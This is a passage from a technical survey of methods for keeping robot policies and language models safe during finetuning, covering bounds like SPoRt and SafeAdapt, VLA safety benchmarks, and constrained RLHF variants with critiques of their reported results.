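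The bound is exact in some cases. Suppose a robot hits a hazard only if it drifts left at all 21 steps, and the base policy drifts left with probability 0.8 at each step. The base policy then fails in 0.8²¹, or 0.92%, of episodes. With α = 1.12, the probability of drifting left can rise to 0.896, which raises the failure rate to 10%.

Most accidents need fewer mistakes than that. If one wrong action at any step causes a crash, making that action 12% more likely at every step raises the failure rate only from 0.9% to about 1%. The formula still gives 9.7%, because it also multiplies the probabilities of the safe actions by 1.12, which are already close to 1 and can't rise that far. Cloete and colleagues describe the excess as artificial probability that doesn't exist in the real system.

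### Training under the cap

In their test task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal without entering a hazard or running out of time, either of which counted as a failure. To keep T small, they let the robot choose a new command only a tenth as often as usual, and cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21. A shorter limit lowers the exponent but causes more timeouts, so they looked for the limit that left the most room to change the policy.

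The study calculated ε from about 10,000 episodes at a confidence level of 99.99999%. With no failures, ε would have been 0.0016, so the base policy must have failed in some episodes. An ε of 0.009 suggests roughly 45 failures. Some or all of these may have been timeouts, but by the study's own definition, the policy's safety rate was below 1.0 before finetuning.

The finetuning algorithm, Projected PPO, adds a small optimisation between the network and the robot. The network outputs a Gaussian distribution over commands, and the optimisation finds the closest Gaussian, measured by KL divergence, that stays within the cap. The robot samples its command from this second Gaussian. PPO updates the network using the results and discourages it from moving far from the policy the robot actually follows. The optimisation takes milliseconds, but it has to run at every step, both in training and in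 use.

For a single command, the largest ratio between a new Gaussian (mean μ, standard deviation σ) and the base policy's (μ₀, σ₀) is

(σ₀/σ) exp((μ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀² − σ²))).

The new standard deviation has to be smaller than the old one, because a wider Gaussian would increase the probability of extreme commands by an unbounded factor. Under the formula, the mean can move by about 0.11 of the base policy's standard deviations when α = 1.12, and by about 2.5 when α = 100. Cloete and colleagues therefore recommend a base policy that varies its commands widely. This may be hard to combine with a low failure rate, because a wider spread reaches more of the dangerous commands.

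| Policy | Average steps to reach the goal | Guaranteed bound on failures | Bound from 1,000 test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 14.0 | 0.9% | about 2.5% |
| Projected PPO, α = 1.12 | 13.7 | about 10% | about 2.5% |
| Projected PPO, α = 100 | 12.0 | none | about 2.5% |

With a bound of about 10%, the robot reached its goal 2.1% sooner. The larger saving of 14.3% came with no guarantee at all.

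The last column shows no sign that finetuning made the robot less safe, even at α = 100. The 2.5% figure is higher than the base policy's 0.9% because the finetuned policy's test was a tenth of the size. If the confidence level was the same, 2.5% corresponds to three or four failures in 1,000 episodes, about as many as the base policy would have.

Cloete and colleagues also applied the cap to a policy that had already been trained to reach the goal without regard for the hazard. At α = 100, this policy needed just 11.3 steps, but its average path ran through the hazard and it failed far more often. As with safety filters, training with the restriction in place worked better than adding it later.

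### If the base policy never fails

If the base policy's failure probability is exactly zero, the bound is zero for any finite α, because zero times α^T is zero. The cap also keeps any action with zero probability at zero, so the finetuned policy can't do anything the base policy never did.

The cap can then be very loose. Suppose a mask removes every dangerous action from the base policy. Raising a safe action's probability from 0.001 to 1 requires α = 1,000 and adds no risk. The mask alone provides the safety, so any finetuning method that keeps the mask would preserve it. The Gaussian policy in the experiment had no such mask.

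Tests can't show that the failure probability is zero, so in practice ε is positive and α matters a great deal. After 1,000 clean episodes, ε is 0.3%, and with α = 1.12 and 21 steps, the bound on the finetuned policy's failure probability is 3.2%. Lowering that bound to 0.1% would take about 32,000 clean episodes of the base policy, but only 2,995 if the finetuned policy were tested directly.

SPoRt's guarantee is available before training starts and covers every policy tried during training. This is an advantage when the robot learns in the real world. In a simulator, where failures do no harm, testing the finished policy is a better use of episodes.

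Larger changes to the policy soon become impossible to certify. Suppose the best action at each step has a probability of 0.5 and finetuning should raise that to 1. This requires α = 2, and 2²¹ is about 2.1 million, so keeping the failure bound at 1% would require about 630 million episodes of the base policy without a failure.

### Finding a box of safe weights

Anisimov and colleagues developed SafeAdapt for a policy that has to learn a new task without forgetting how to be safe on the old one. Forgetting happens because the same weights control behaviour on both tasks. SafeAdapt looks for a range around each weight such that every network within those ranges is safe on the old task. Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per weight. The method has three stages:

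1. Label every action in every state of the old task as safe or unsafe, and list the safety-critical states, which have at least one unsafe action.
2. Find a large box around the base policy's weights in which every network prefers a safe action in every safety-critical state.
3. Finetune on the new task with PPO. After each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest end.

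The second stage has to cover infinitely many networks, so it uses interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a network has one input, equal to 1, and multiplies it by a weight of 3 to score a safe action and by a weight of 1 to score an unsafe one. If each weight can move by up to 0.5, the safe action scores between 2.5 and 3.5 and the unsafe one between 0.5 and 1.5. The safe action always scores higher, so every network in the box chooses it. If each weight could move by up to 1.2, the ranges would be 1.8 to 4.2 and −0.2 to 2.2, which overlap, so some networks in that box could choose the unsafe action.

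In a network with several layers, the method passes the ranges from one layer to the next. The resulting ranges always contain the true scores but are usually too wide, because the calculation combines worst cases that can't all happen together. The method may therefore reject a safe box, but it never accepts an unsafe one.

SafeAdapt finds the box by maximising the sum of the logarithms of its half-widths, subject to the safety condition. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, the same technique that causes problems when the cost limit is zero. A poorly tuned multiplier is less dangerous here because a separate check must confirm the box before finetuning can use it.

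The search comes from *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025), which found that the largest box isn't always the most useful. In one example, the boxes that allowed the best performance on the next task appeared early in the search. Later boxes were larger, but the search seemed to have widened the ranges of weights that hardly affect the output while keeping the important weights almost fixed. The method therefore saves several boxes during the search.

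### Why a threshold of M/(1+M) is enough

The safety condition depends on which action has the highest probability. This makes it hard to optimise, because the most probable action can change abruptly as the weights change. SafeAdapt instead requires the total probability of the safe actions, which changes smoothly, to exceed M/(1+M) in every safety-critical state, where M is the largest number of safe actions in any of those states.

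If a state has m safe actions whose probabilities add up to more than m/(1+m), their average probability is more than 1/(1+m), so at least one of them has a probability above 1/(1+m). The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1/(1+m), so the most probable action must be safe. Since m/(1+m) increases with m, the threshold for M works in every state.

Both test environments have four moves, so a safety-critical state has at most three safe ones and a threshold of 3/4 is enough. A simple majority would not be enough, because if three safe moves each have a probability of 0.2 and the unsafe one has 0.4, the policy picks the unsafe one even though the safe moves have 60% of the probability.

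The condition is stricter than necessary. Anisimov and colleagues give the example of one safe action with a probability of 0.25 and four unsafe ones with 0.1875 each. The policy picks the safe action because it is the most probable, even though 0.25 is well below the threshold of 1/2. Multiplying all the scores by the same number greater than 1 before the softmax reduces this problem, because it raises the most probable action's probability without changing the ranking. A factor of ten raises the safe action's probability to about 0.82, which meets the condition.

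The base policy has to meet the threshold too, since it is at the centre of the box. Training on reward alone doesn't ensure this, because reward does little to teach the policy the right action in states it rarely visits. Anisimov and colleagues therefore trained their base policies further on the list of safe actions until the policies were safe in every critical state.

### Results on Frozen Lake and Poisoned Apple

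In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a grid to a goal without falling into holes, which are in different places in the old and new tasks. In Poisoned Apple, it must collect safe apples and avoid poisoned ones, whose positions also change. Anisimov and colleagues compared SafeAdapt with plain PPO finetuning and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalizes changes to weights, more heavily for those that mattered more on the old task. A strong enough reward can outweigh EWC's penalty, but SafeAdapt keeps every weight inside its box regardless of the reward.

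The table gives the share of runs in which the finetuned policy was safe in an episode of the old task, followed by its success rate on the new task.

| Environment | Plain finetuning | EWC | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, standard 4×4 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 0.60 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 4×4 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.30 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Frozen Lake, diagonal 6×6 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
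| Frozen Lake, diagonal 8×8 | 0.00 / 1.00 | 0.12 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.88 |
| Poisoned Apple, 5×5 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

On the standard Frozen Lake grid, plain finetuning left the policy safe in 88% of the safety-critical states, yet nine out of ten runs ended in a hole. That rate was the same in every run, which is consistent with a mistake at one square out of eight. A mistake at a single square is enough to put the agent in a hole if the policy's path goes through that square.

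In Poisoned Apple, plain finetuning and EWC also left mistakes in an average of 7% of the safety-critical states. The agent never reached those states in the test episodes, but it might have from a different starting position. SafeAdapt's guarantee covers all safety-critical states, including those the policy doesn't normally visit.

The base policy had a success rate of 1.00 on the new Poisoned Apple task before finetuning, so average reward is more informative. An agent succeeds if it collects the safe apples, even if it also picks up a poisoned one. The base policy earned an average reward of −0.04, plain finetuning and SafeAdapt earned 0.96, and EWC earned 0.86. EWC's average and spread are consistent with the agent taking a poisoned apple on the new task in one run out of ten.

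SafeAdapt preserves safety on the old task but not necessarily skill. On the standard Frozen Lake grid, one of its ten policies no longer reached the old goal, although it never fell into a hole. In Poisoned Apple, its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as with plain finetuning.

The drop to 0.88 on the largest grid is weak evidence about how the method scales. It may come from a single failure, since 0.88 matches seven successes in eight runs, although the paper reports ten runs. Some decline is plausible, because Anisimov and colleagues used the same network for every grid size. A larger grid has more safety-critical states, and each one restricts the same weights.

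Forgetting also affects policies trained with safety constraints. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed during learning. One robot ran under a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second and lost or regained a leg every million steps. When the task changed, violations under CPO rose sharply. A safety-aware version of EWC reduced this effect but earned less reward. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) also warns that a policy can keep its task performance but become less safe.

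### Where SafeAdapt's guarantee stops

SafeAdapt's proof requires a complete list of safety-critical states. A program can generate the list for a small grid from a rule such as "moving towards an adjacent hole is unsafe", but a robot's camera can produce far too many images to list.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, who work mainly with classifiers, check a random sample when they can't check every case, and add a margin for unsampled cases. If all 1,000 sampled cases are safe throughout the box, one of their formulas guarantees, with 95% confidence, safety in only about 96% of cases. That figure would be unreliable for a reinforcement learning policy, because finetuning changes which states the policy visits.

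The labels also have to be correct. They are based on only one step of lookahead, so they can miss actions that make a later failure unavoidable. The proof rules this out by assuming that every safety-critical state has a safe action. Anisimov and colleagues suggest taking the labels from a shield instead, which would also mark those actions.

The guarantee also requires the policy to always take its most probable action. PPO normally samples actions randomly during training, so the guarantee doesn't cover training episodes on the old task, even though every intermediate policy would be safe without this randomness.

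The guarantee also applies only to the old task. This is what the engineer wants if finetuning changes the reward but the robot and its surroundings stay the same. If the holes move, the policy can lead the robot into the new ones during and after training. Once the policy has learned to avoid them, a second box could protect that behaviour too. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues handle several tasks by keeping the weights where all the boxes overlap, so each extra task can only reduce the room for learning. A box is also not guaranteed to contain a policy that can do the next task.

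Interval bounds also become looser as networks become deeper and wider. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect the ranges for early layers to shrink until those layers are effectively frozen. In one experiment, they trained a whole image classifier on the first task and then finetuned only its final layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the interval bounds on a linear final layer are exact, because each output has its own weights and all the worst cases can happen together. But a policy can learn much less if only its final layer can change.

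### Choosing between the two methods

| | SPoRt | SafeAdapt |
|---|---|---|
| What finetuning can't exceed | A factor of α on every action's probability | A fixed range for every weight |
| What engineers need | Many test episodes of the base policy | A complete and correct list of unsafe actions, for finitely many states |
| How the policy chooses actions | At random, from a Gaussian in the practical version | Always the most probable action |
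| What the method proves | Failure probability of at most ε α^T, with the confidence of the original test | No unsafe action on the old task |
| What weakens it | Long episodes | Deep or wide networks |
| What must stay the same | The starting conditions and the environment | The old task, including which actions are unsafe |

Only SafeAdapt can prove a safety rate of exactly 1.0, but it needs knowledge that SPoRt doesn't. Anyone with that knowledge could more simply use the list of unsafe actions as a mask. A mask would give the same protection on the old task, work for stochastic policies, and leave the weights free to change.

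Anisimov and colleagues object that such a filter hides forgetting instead of preventing it, and that the system then depends on the filter at runtime, as Yun and colleagues' quadrotor did. SafeAdapt uses the labels only before finetuning, so its policy stays safe on a robot that can't look them up. If a robot can look them up, the mask is probably the better choice, because it can't prevent the policy from learning a safe solution that lies outside the box.

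Neither method is ready for a large robot model that works from camera images. SafeAdapt would need a list of dangerous images and useful bounds on a very deep network. SPoRt needs neither, but over 300 steps a cap of 1.12 multiplies the failure bound by more than 10¹⁴.

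## How close have finetuned robot policies come?

Finetuning makes robot policies safer, but recent methods still leave safety violations in a large share of episodes. Most of these methods allow violations up to a set limit or only try to reduce failures, rather than aiming for zero. The few results without a recorded failure come from small tests, such as 165 episodes of one type of tabletop task or four training runs of a trotting robot.

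### How a vision-language-action model controls a robot

Most of this work uses vision-language-action models (VLAs). *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder converts camera images into a form that a language model can process. The language model combines them with a written instruction, such as "pick up the red block and place it in the bowl". An action decoder turns the result into motor commands. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on images and text from the internet, then train the whole system to imitate recorded robot demonstrations. One large collection contains about a million demonstrations from 22 types of robot.

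Two features of VLAs make a safety rate of 1.0 especially hard to reach. A VLA receives images instead of the full state, so if a full cup and an empty one look the same from the camera's angle, it has to choose an action that is safe for both. Many VLAs also produce several commands at once. In the ManiGuard tests, the policies carried out eight commands before receiving new images, so they couldn't react to a glass that started to slip after the first command.

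### Imitating only safe demonstrations

The simplest way to make a VLA safer is to train it to imitate safe behaviour. For ManiGuard, Peng and colleagues collected 8,000 demonstrations, 40 for each of 200 household tasks, and discarded any that failed the task or broke a safety rule. They finetuned four VLAs on this data without reinforcement learning and tested each in 600 episodes under the standard conditions.

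The safe success rate rose from almost zero to between 7.5% and 29.8%. Every demonstration was safe, but the finetuned policies still broke a rule in 21% to 42% of the episodes in which they touched a relevant object. On tasks with a cabinet, safe success stayed near zero even when the number of demonstrations per task increased from 8 to 40. Peng and colleagues suggest that policies may need examples of near misses and recoveries, which smooth demonstrations may lack.

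Finetuning also raised the overall violation rate of two policies, because they acted more often. The small model SmolVLA's rate rose from 16.8% to 37.3%. A stronger model, π₀.₅, touched a relevant object in 84% of episodes after finetuning, up from 41%, but the share of those episodes that included a violation fell from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate therefore fell from 22.3% to 17.5%. Policies with similar task success can still have different violation rates. π₀.₅ and its predecessor π₀ completed 31.8% and 32.0% of tasks, but π₀ broke a rule in 23.8% of episodes, compared with 17.5% for π₀.₅.

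Stating the safety rule in the instruction, during both training and testing, had mixed effects. When the rule was to close a jar before lifting it, π₀.₅ stayed safe in 74% of the episodes in which it touched something, compared with 61% when the rule wasn't stated. On stacking tasks, stating the rule lowered this rate from 70% to 62%.

No policy broke a rule on the 55 Clutter tasks, in which the arm retrieves an object from among dense tableware. Safe success ranged from 0% to 81.2%, so some policies got perfect safety scores without ever completing a task. Each policy attempted each task three times, and 165 episodes without a violation are compatible with a violation rate of up to 1.8%, or up to 5.3% if the three attempts at each task count as only one independent test.

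Peng and colleagues also compared simulation with a real robot arm. For each of 12 combinations of policy, task family and test condition, they ran 30 episodes in simulation and 30 on the arm. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88 for safe success rates but only 0.09 for violation rates. The real scenes matched the simulated ones only approximately, and a person judged the real episodes while software judged the simulated ones. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a violation rate of zero in simulation as evidence of zero on a real robot.

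### SafeVLA: a limit on average cost

SafeVLA, a method from 2025, finetunes a VLA with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier on the average total cost per episode. Its benchmark, Safety-CHORES, puts a wheeled robot with an arm in simulated homes, where the hazards include tight corners, fragile objects and dangerous equipment.

In *ShieldVLA*'s tests, SafeVLA reduced the average cost of navigation tasks from 13.2 to 1.82 and raised the safe success rate from 0.45 to 0.59. On the harder task of fetching objects, the cost fell only from 14.1 to 8.98, while safe success rose from 0.15 to 0.34. *ShieldVLA* doesn't give the cost limits used for SafeVLA, but it copies SafeVLA's policy-update settings on these tasks and gives its own method budgets well above zero, at 2.32 for navigation and 8.67 for fetching.

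*VLSA* (2025) criticises SafeVLA for relying on reinforcement learning alone, which usually makes safety a soft objective rather than a hard constraint. *VLSA* proposes a runtime filter instead.

### ShieldVLA: pursuing either reward or recovery

ShieldVLA still uses reinforcement learning, but it doesn't weigh reward against cost in every state. A learned critic decides whether each training update should pursue the task or restore safety. The method has four steps:

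1. A separate vision-language model scores each camera frame on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it.
2. A simple statistical model converts the scores into a safety margin ℓ, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. To fit it, the developers need only a label for each episode that records whether anything unsafe happened.
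3. A critic Q learns to estimate the worst margin that will follow an action if the robot then acts as safely as it can.
4. If the critic's value for the policy's average action is above a threshold δ, the update pursues reward alone. Otherwise, it ignores reward and changes the policy's action to raise Q.

After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic or any other filter.

The critic resembles the safety value of a reachability-based filter, but it learns from experience and doesn't need a model of the robot. Its target is

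Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s) + γ min{ℓ(s), E[max Q(s′, a′)]},

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the next action a′. Even a perfectly trained critic of this kind can approve dangerous actions. The formula averages over the possible next states, so a 1% chance of a collision with a value of −0.5 hardly matters if the value is otherwise 0.3. Discounting also hides distant dangers. With γ = 0.99 and a margin of 0.3 until the collision, an unavoidable collision 30 steps away with a value of −0.1 still leaves Q slightly above zero. A threshold δ above zero catches more of these cases, but not all of them.

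The tests of ShieldVLA used five simulated environments, with 200 episodes in each. In Dubins-VL, a small vision-language controller, rather than a full VLA, drives a car seen from above. In TurtleBot-Nav, a small wheeled robot travels to a coloured ball. In Franka-Reach, a robot arm reaches past a cylinder. The other two environments come from Safety-CHORES.

| Environment | ShieldVLA's cost budget | Cost without a constraint | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA |
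|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL | 3.0 | 45.7 | 2.66 | 1.30 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| TurtleBot-Nav | 3.0 | 22.2 | 14.6 | 6.90 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Safety-CHORES navigation | 2.32 | 13.2 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Safety-CHORES fetching | 8.67 | 14.1 | 8.98 | 5.50 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Franka-Reach | 2.0 | 45.0 | 13.4 | 3.50 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

ShieldVLA had a lower cost and a higher safe success rate than SafeVLA in every comparison, with an average gain of 0.13 in safe success. It was not designed to reach zero cost and did not do so, and in TurtleBot-Nav and Franka-Reach its cost was well above its own budget.

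The paper's main result is a 57% lower cost than SafeVLA, but the costs in its results table give an average reduction of about 47%. The 57% figure requires a cost of zero in Dubins-VL, which the paper's text reports but the table contradicts.

The safety rate can't be calculated from these costs alone. In TurtleBot-Nav, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends too close to the obstacle, and a test episode can last 400 steps. An average cost of 6.9 therefore means that at least 1.7% of episodes were unsafe. At most 46% were unsafe, since 54% were both safe and successful.

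Other versions of the method came closer to zero cost. On Dubins-VL, raising δ from 0 to 0.15 reduced the average cost from 4.24 to 0.08, which is still 16 unsafe steps over 200 episodes. Success barely changed, from 0.42 to 0.41. In the other environments, the researchers replaced the graded margin with a simple record of collisions. In Franka-Reach, this cut the cost from 3.50 to 1.20, but safe success fell from 0.45 to 0.25.

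### SafeDojo: practising in a predicted world

SafeVLA learns from actual violations. One of its training runs accumulated 4,282 unsafe episodes, according to *SafeDojo* (2026). *SafeDojo* avoids collecting new unsafe episodes by training the policy inside a world model, a large video model that predicts what the camera will see after each set of commands. The researchers trained the world model on 1,500 recorded simulator episodes for each group of tasks, and half of those episodes included collisions.

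A small network predicts the probability of a collision at each step of an imagined episode. The cost of the episode is the average of its 16 highest probabilities, so hundreds of safe steps don't dilute a short dangerous moment. Training uses a Lagrange multiplier with a limit of 0.2 on the average cost. No policy could meet a limit of zero, because the network always predicts a probability above zero, even for a policy that never touches anything.

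Meeting the limit also did little to ensure safety. On the task that the researchers used to tune the method, the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the limit, but the policy still hit something in 28% of test episodes. Safe success on this task depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates. It was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6.

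The main test used 16 simulated table-top tasks with an obstacle near the target object. *SafeDojo* doesn't state the number of test episodes, but every result for a single task is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 episodes per task. All the methods in the table started from the same VLA, which the researchers had finetuned on collision-free demonstrations.

| Method | Task success | Episodes without a collision | Safe success |
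|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1% | 63.9% | 39.0% |
| AEGIS, the runtime filter from *VLSA* | 32.4% | 81.5% | 28.5% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 72.8% | 53.3% |

SafeDojo's safe success rate was eight percentage points higher than SafeVLA's, but its share of episodes without a collision was only 1.5 points higher, so most of the gain came from completing more tasks. On a second set of tasks, with the obstacle farther from the target but in the arm's path, the two methods' safe success rates were 49.6% and 49.5%.

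The runtime filter prevented more collisions than either, but it also stopped the robot from completing many tasks. With the filter, the robot had no collisions on two of the 16 tasks. It completed one of them 82% of the time and never completed the other.

In tests on real robot arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks, SafeDojo completed 38 of the 50 trials, 35 of them without touching the obstacle. SafeVLA completed 20, 18 of them safely. WoVR, which also trains in a world model but has no safety constraint, completed 33, but only 11 safely. The safety signal therefore seems to transfer to real robots, although 50 trials are too few to measure small differences.

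### Failures during finetuning

A robot that learns in the real world can break things during training. *Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent failures that would need a person to step in, such as pushing an object out of reach. Before finetuning, it trains a world model to predict failures a few steps ahead and a recovery policy to avoid them. During finetuning, the recovery policy takes over whenever the predicted risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold.

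The method allows some risk because its threshold is positive, and its supporting theorem assumes that the recovery policy sometimes chooses a risky action. In four simulated tasks, the method reduced failed episodes by an average of 43.6% compared with the same training without these protections. It still had between 879 and 3,393 failed episodes per million training steps.

Li and colleagues also finetuned the same starting policies with CPO, P3O and PPO-Lagrangian. These algorithms ended with much lower returns than the new method. When the task was to push an object to a target inside a boundary, their returns were between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594. The researchers suggest that the objectives of standard safe algorithms move a policy away from what it learned in pretraining.

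Li and colleagues finetuned policies on a real robot arm, with 50 training episodes for each of three tasks. The recovery system reduced the number of failing steps by 73.1%. Finetuning raised the average return by 11.3% with the recovery system and by 15% without it, but the policy without it started from a lower return. After finetuning, the policy with the recovery system had the higher return on two of the three tasks. Li and colleagues report returns instead of task success rates, so the effect on safe success is unknown.

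In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) came closer to zero safety violations by also limiting what finetuning could change. They trained a policy to make a four-legged robot trot and jump in one simulator, then finetuned it in another simulator and on the real robot. A recovery policy returned the robot to a stable stance when it tilted too far.

Their main change was to use low-rank adaptation, which developers often use to finetune language models. It leaves a layer's original weights W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

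W = W₀ + BA.

In the rank-1 version, B is a single column and A is a single row. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, but its rank-1 update has only 512 numbers to train. Across the whole policy, this reduced the number of trainable parameters by about 99%.

| Finetuning method | Average failures per run, trotting | Average failures per run, jumping |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, no protection | 14.25 | 69.0 |
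| All weights, with recovery policy | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 update, with recovery policy | 0.0 | 2.0 |

The averages cover four training runs, and failures include falls, collisions and joint-limit violations. The paper's text reports 27 failures for full finetuning on jumping, but the table lists 17.5. The text also describes the rank-1 method as free of failures in every run, but the table's average of 2.0 for jumping means eight failures over four runs, so the method reached zero only for trotting. The paper doesn't specify whether these counts come from the simulator or the real robot.

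Four trotting runs without a failure are weak evidence about the next run, since they are compatible with up to a 53% chance of at least one failure per run. The comparison between the last two rows is more informative, because both methods had the same recovery policy. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the low-rank form filters out destabilising changes, and they found that it also made the robot's commands smoother. However, limiting the rank restricts only the form of each layer's update, not its size, so unlike SafeAdapt's box of safe weights, it can't guarantee that the policy stays safe.

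The rank-1 method not only failed fewer times but also learned faster than full finetuning. In the second simulator, it reached the policy's original performance in 46.5% less time on average. After an hour of jumping practice on the real robot, it had raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full finetuning levelled off near −15.

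## What does the requirement become for language models?

For a language model, a safety rate of 1.0 means that the chance of a harmful response is zero. Developers know exactly how each new word changes the text, but they have no exact definition of harm and usually rely on another model to recognise it. A robot's designers, by contrast, can define a collision exactly but can't be sure how the brakes will behave.

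### A harmful response as the unsafe event

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh et al., 2025) treats writing a response as a CMDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Once the prompt is fixed, the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. A policy that never fails therefore exists as long as every prompt has at least one harmless response, and a refusal is nearly always harmless.

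To measure harm, developers usually train a second language model, the judge, on responses that people have labelled, and use its score as the cost. The text the judge should score depends on the system. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this reasoning can contain harmful details even when the final answer is a refusal.

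For a language model, the starting state is the prompt. Users can write anything, so nobody can list all the prompts or say how common each will be. Some users also look for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites an attack on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 in which automatically generated prompts succeeded every time. A low average failure rate on ordinary prompts offers little protection against an attacker, who can send the worst prompt repeatedly.

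### Safe RLHF limits the average

The usual way to finetune an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the language model is trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also mark each response as safe or unsafe under 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings trained the reward model, and the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model.

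The cost model gives a borderline response a score of zero. A score of C corresponds to an estimated probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) that the response is harmful. Scores of −2 and −0.1 both count as safe, although they correspond to probabilities of about 12% and 47.5%.

Dai and colleagues first stated the strict problem, in which every response must score zero or less. They then replaced it with a limit on the average score, because standard reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every response is safe. They enforced the limit with an adaptive Lagrange multiplier.

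Researchers applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small assistant model. Before the second and third rounds, they looked for prompts that made the current model respond harmfully and added them to the training set. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. On the usual Elo scale, the human ratings imply that people would prefer Beaver-v3's response to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

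A rate of 2.45% is still one harmful response in 41. The third round of training mostly kept harmlessness at its existing level, which Dai and colleagues attribute to the model already being safe enough.

### Penalising each unsafe response

Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), by Peng, Guo and colleagues, counts every safe response as zero cost, so that very safe responses can't offset unsafe ones. For the responses in each training batch that the judge rates safe, the update optimizes only helpfulness. For the unsafe ones, it weights helpfulness by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), where λ is a penalty that can only rise. In the Alpaca experiment, λ started at 1 and had a maximum of 15, so the weight on helpfulness could fall from 1/2 to 1/16.

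The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, a method that trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The cost model from training scored responses to new prompts from the same dataset, and GPT-4o scored responses to prompts mostly from other collections.

| Model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
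| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Supervised only | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still produce unsafe responses. On Alpaca, Safe RLHF's average cost was −12.5, far below the limit of zero, yet 9.4% of its responses were unsafe according to the same cost model. RePO was safer on both models and with both judges, and it didn't reduce helpfulness. On Llama, however, SACPO increased helpfulness far more, but almost half its responses were unsafe.

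RePO's best result is still one unsafe response in 26. More training would be limited by a shortage of failures, as in robotics, because the update optimizes only helpfulness whenever a batch contains no unsafe response.

### A confidence test on the average cost

Chittepu and colleagues release a model only if it passes a statistical test of its average cost. To make a pass more likely, they train under a stricter constraint, in which the average cost plus K standard deviations must stay within the limit. K is larger when the training batches are small or the final test is small.

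This constraint can catch some cases in which safe responses offset unsafe ones. If half of a model's responses score −10 and half score +5, as in the earlier example, the average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5. With batches of 64, a final test of 4,000 responses and 90% confidence, the researchers' settings give K ≈ 0.69. The constrained quantity is about 2.7, so training would keep pushing the cost down. The final test is much more lenient because its margin shrinks as the number of responses grows. Its upper bound would be about −2.35, so the model would be released even though half its responses are unsafe.

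In 30 trials with a limit of zero and an allowed error of 10%, the method never returned a model whose true average cost was above the limit. That result is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%, just within the allowance. The trials reused data from one pool, so they weren't fully independent.

In another experiment, with one run for each limit, both this method and Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7, but only this method met −9 and −12. The cost model classified 97% to 99% of the responses from the method's three main models as safe.

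GPT-4 also compared the two methods' Llama3.2-3B responses to 100 new prompts. For harmlessness, it preferred the new method's response in 46 cases and Safe RLHF's in 29, with 25 ties. For helpfulness, it preferred the new method's in 55 cases and Safe RLHF's in 30. Another successor, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

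### Searching for a safe response without retraining

InferenceGuard, by Ji and colleagues, leaves the model's weights alone and controls which of its possible responses the user sees. It adds the remaining safety budget z to the state. The budget starts at d, and after each step it becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ,

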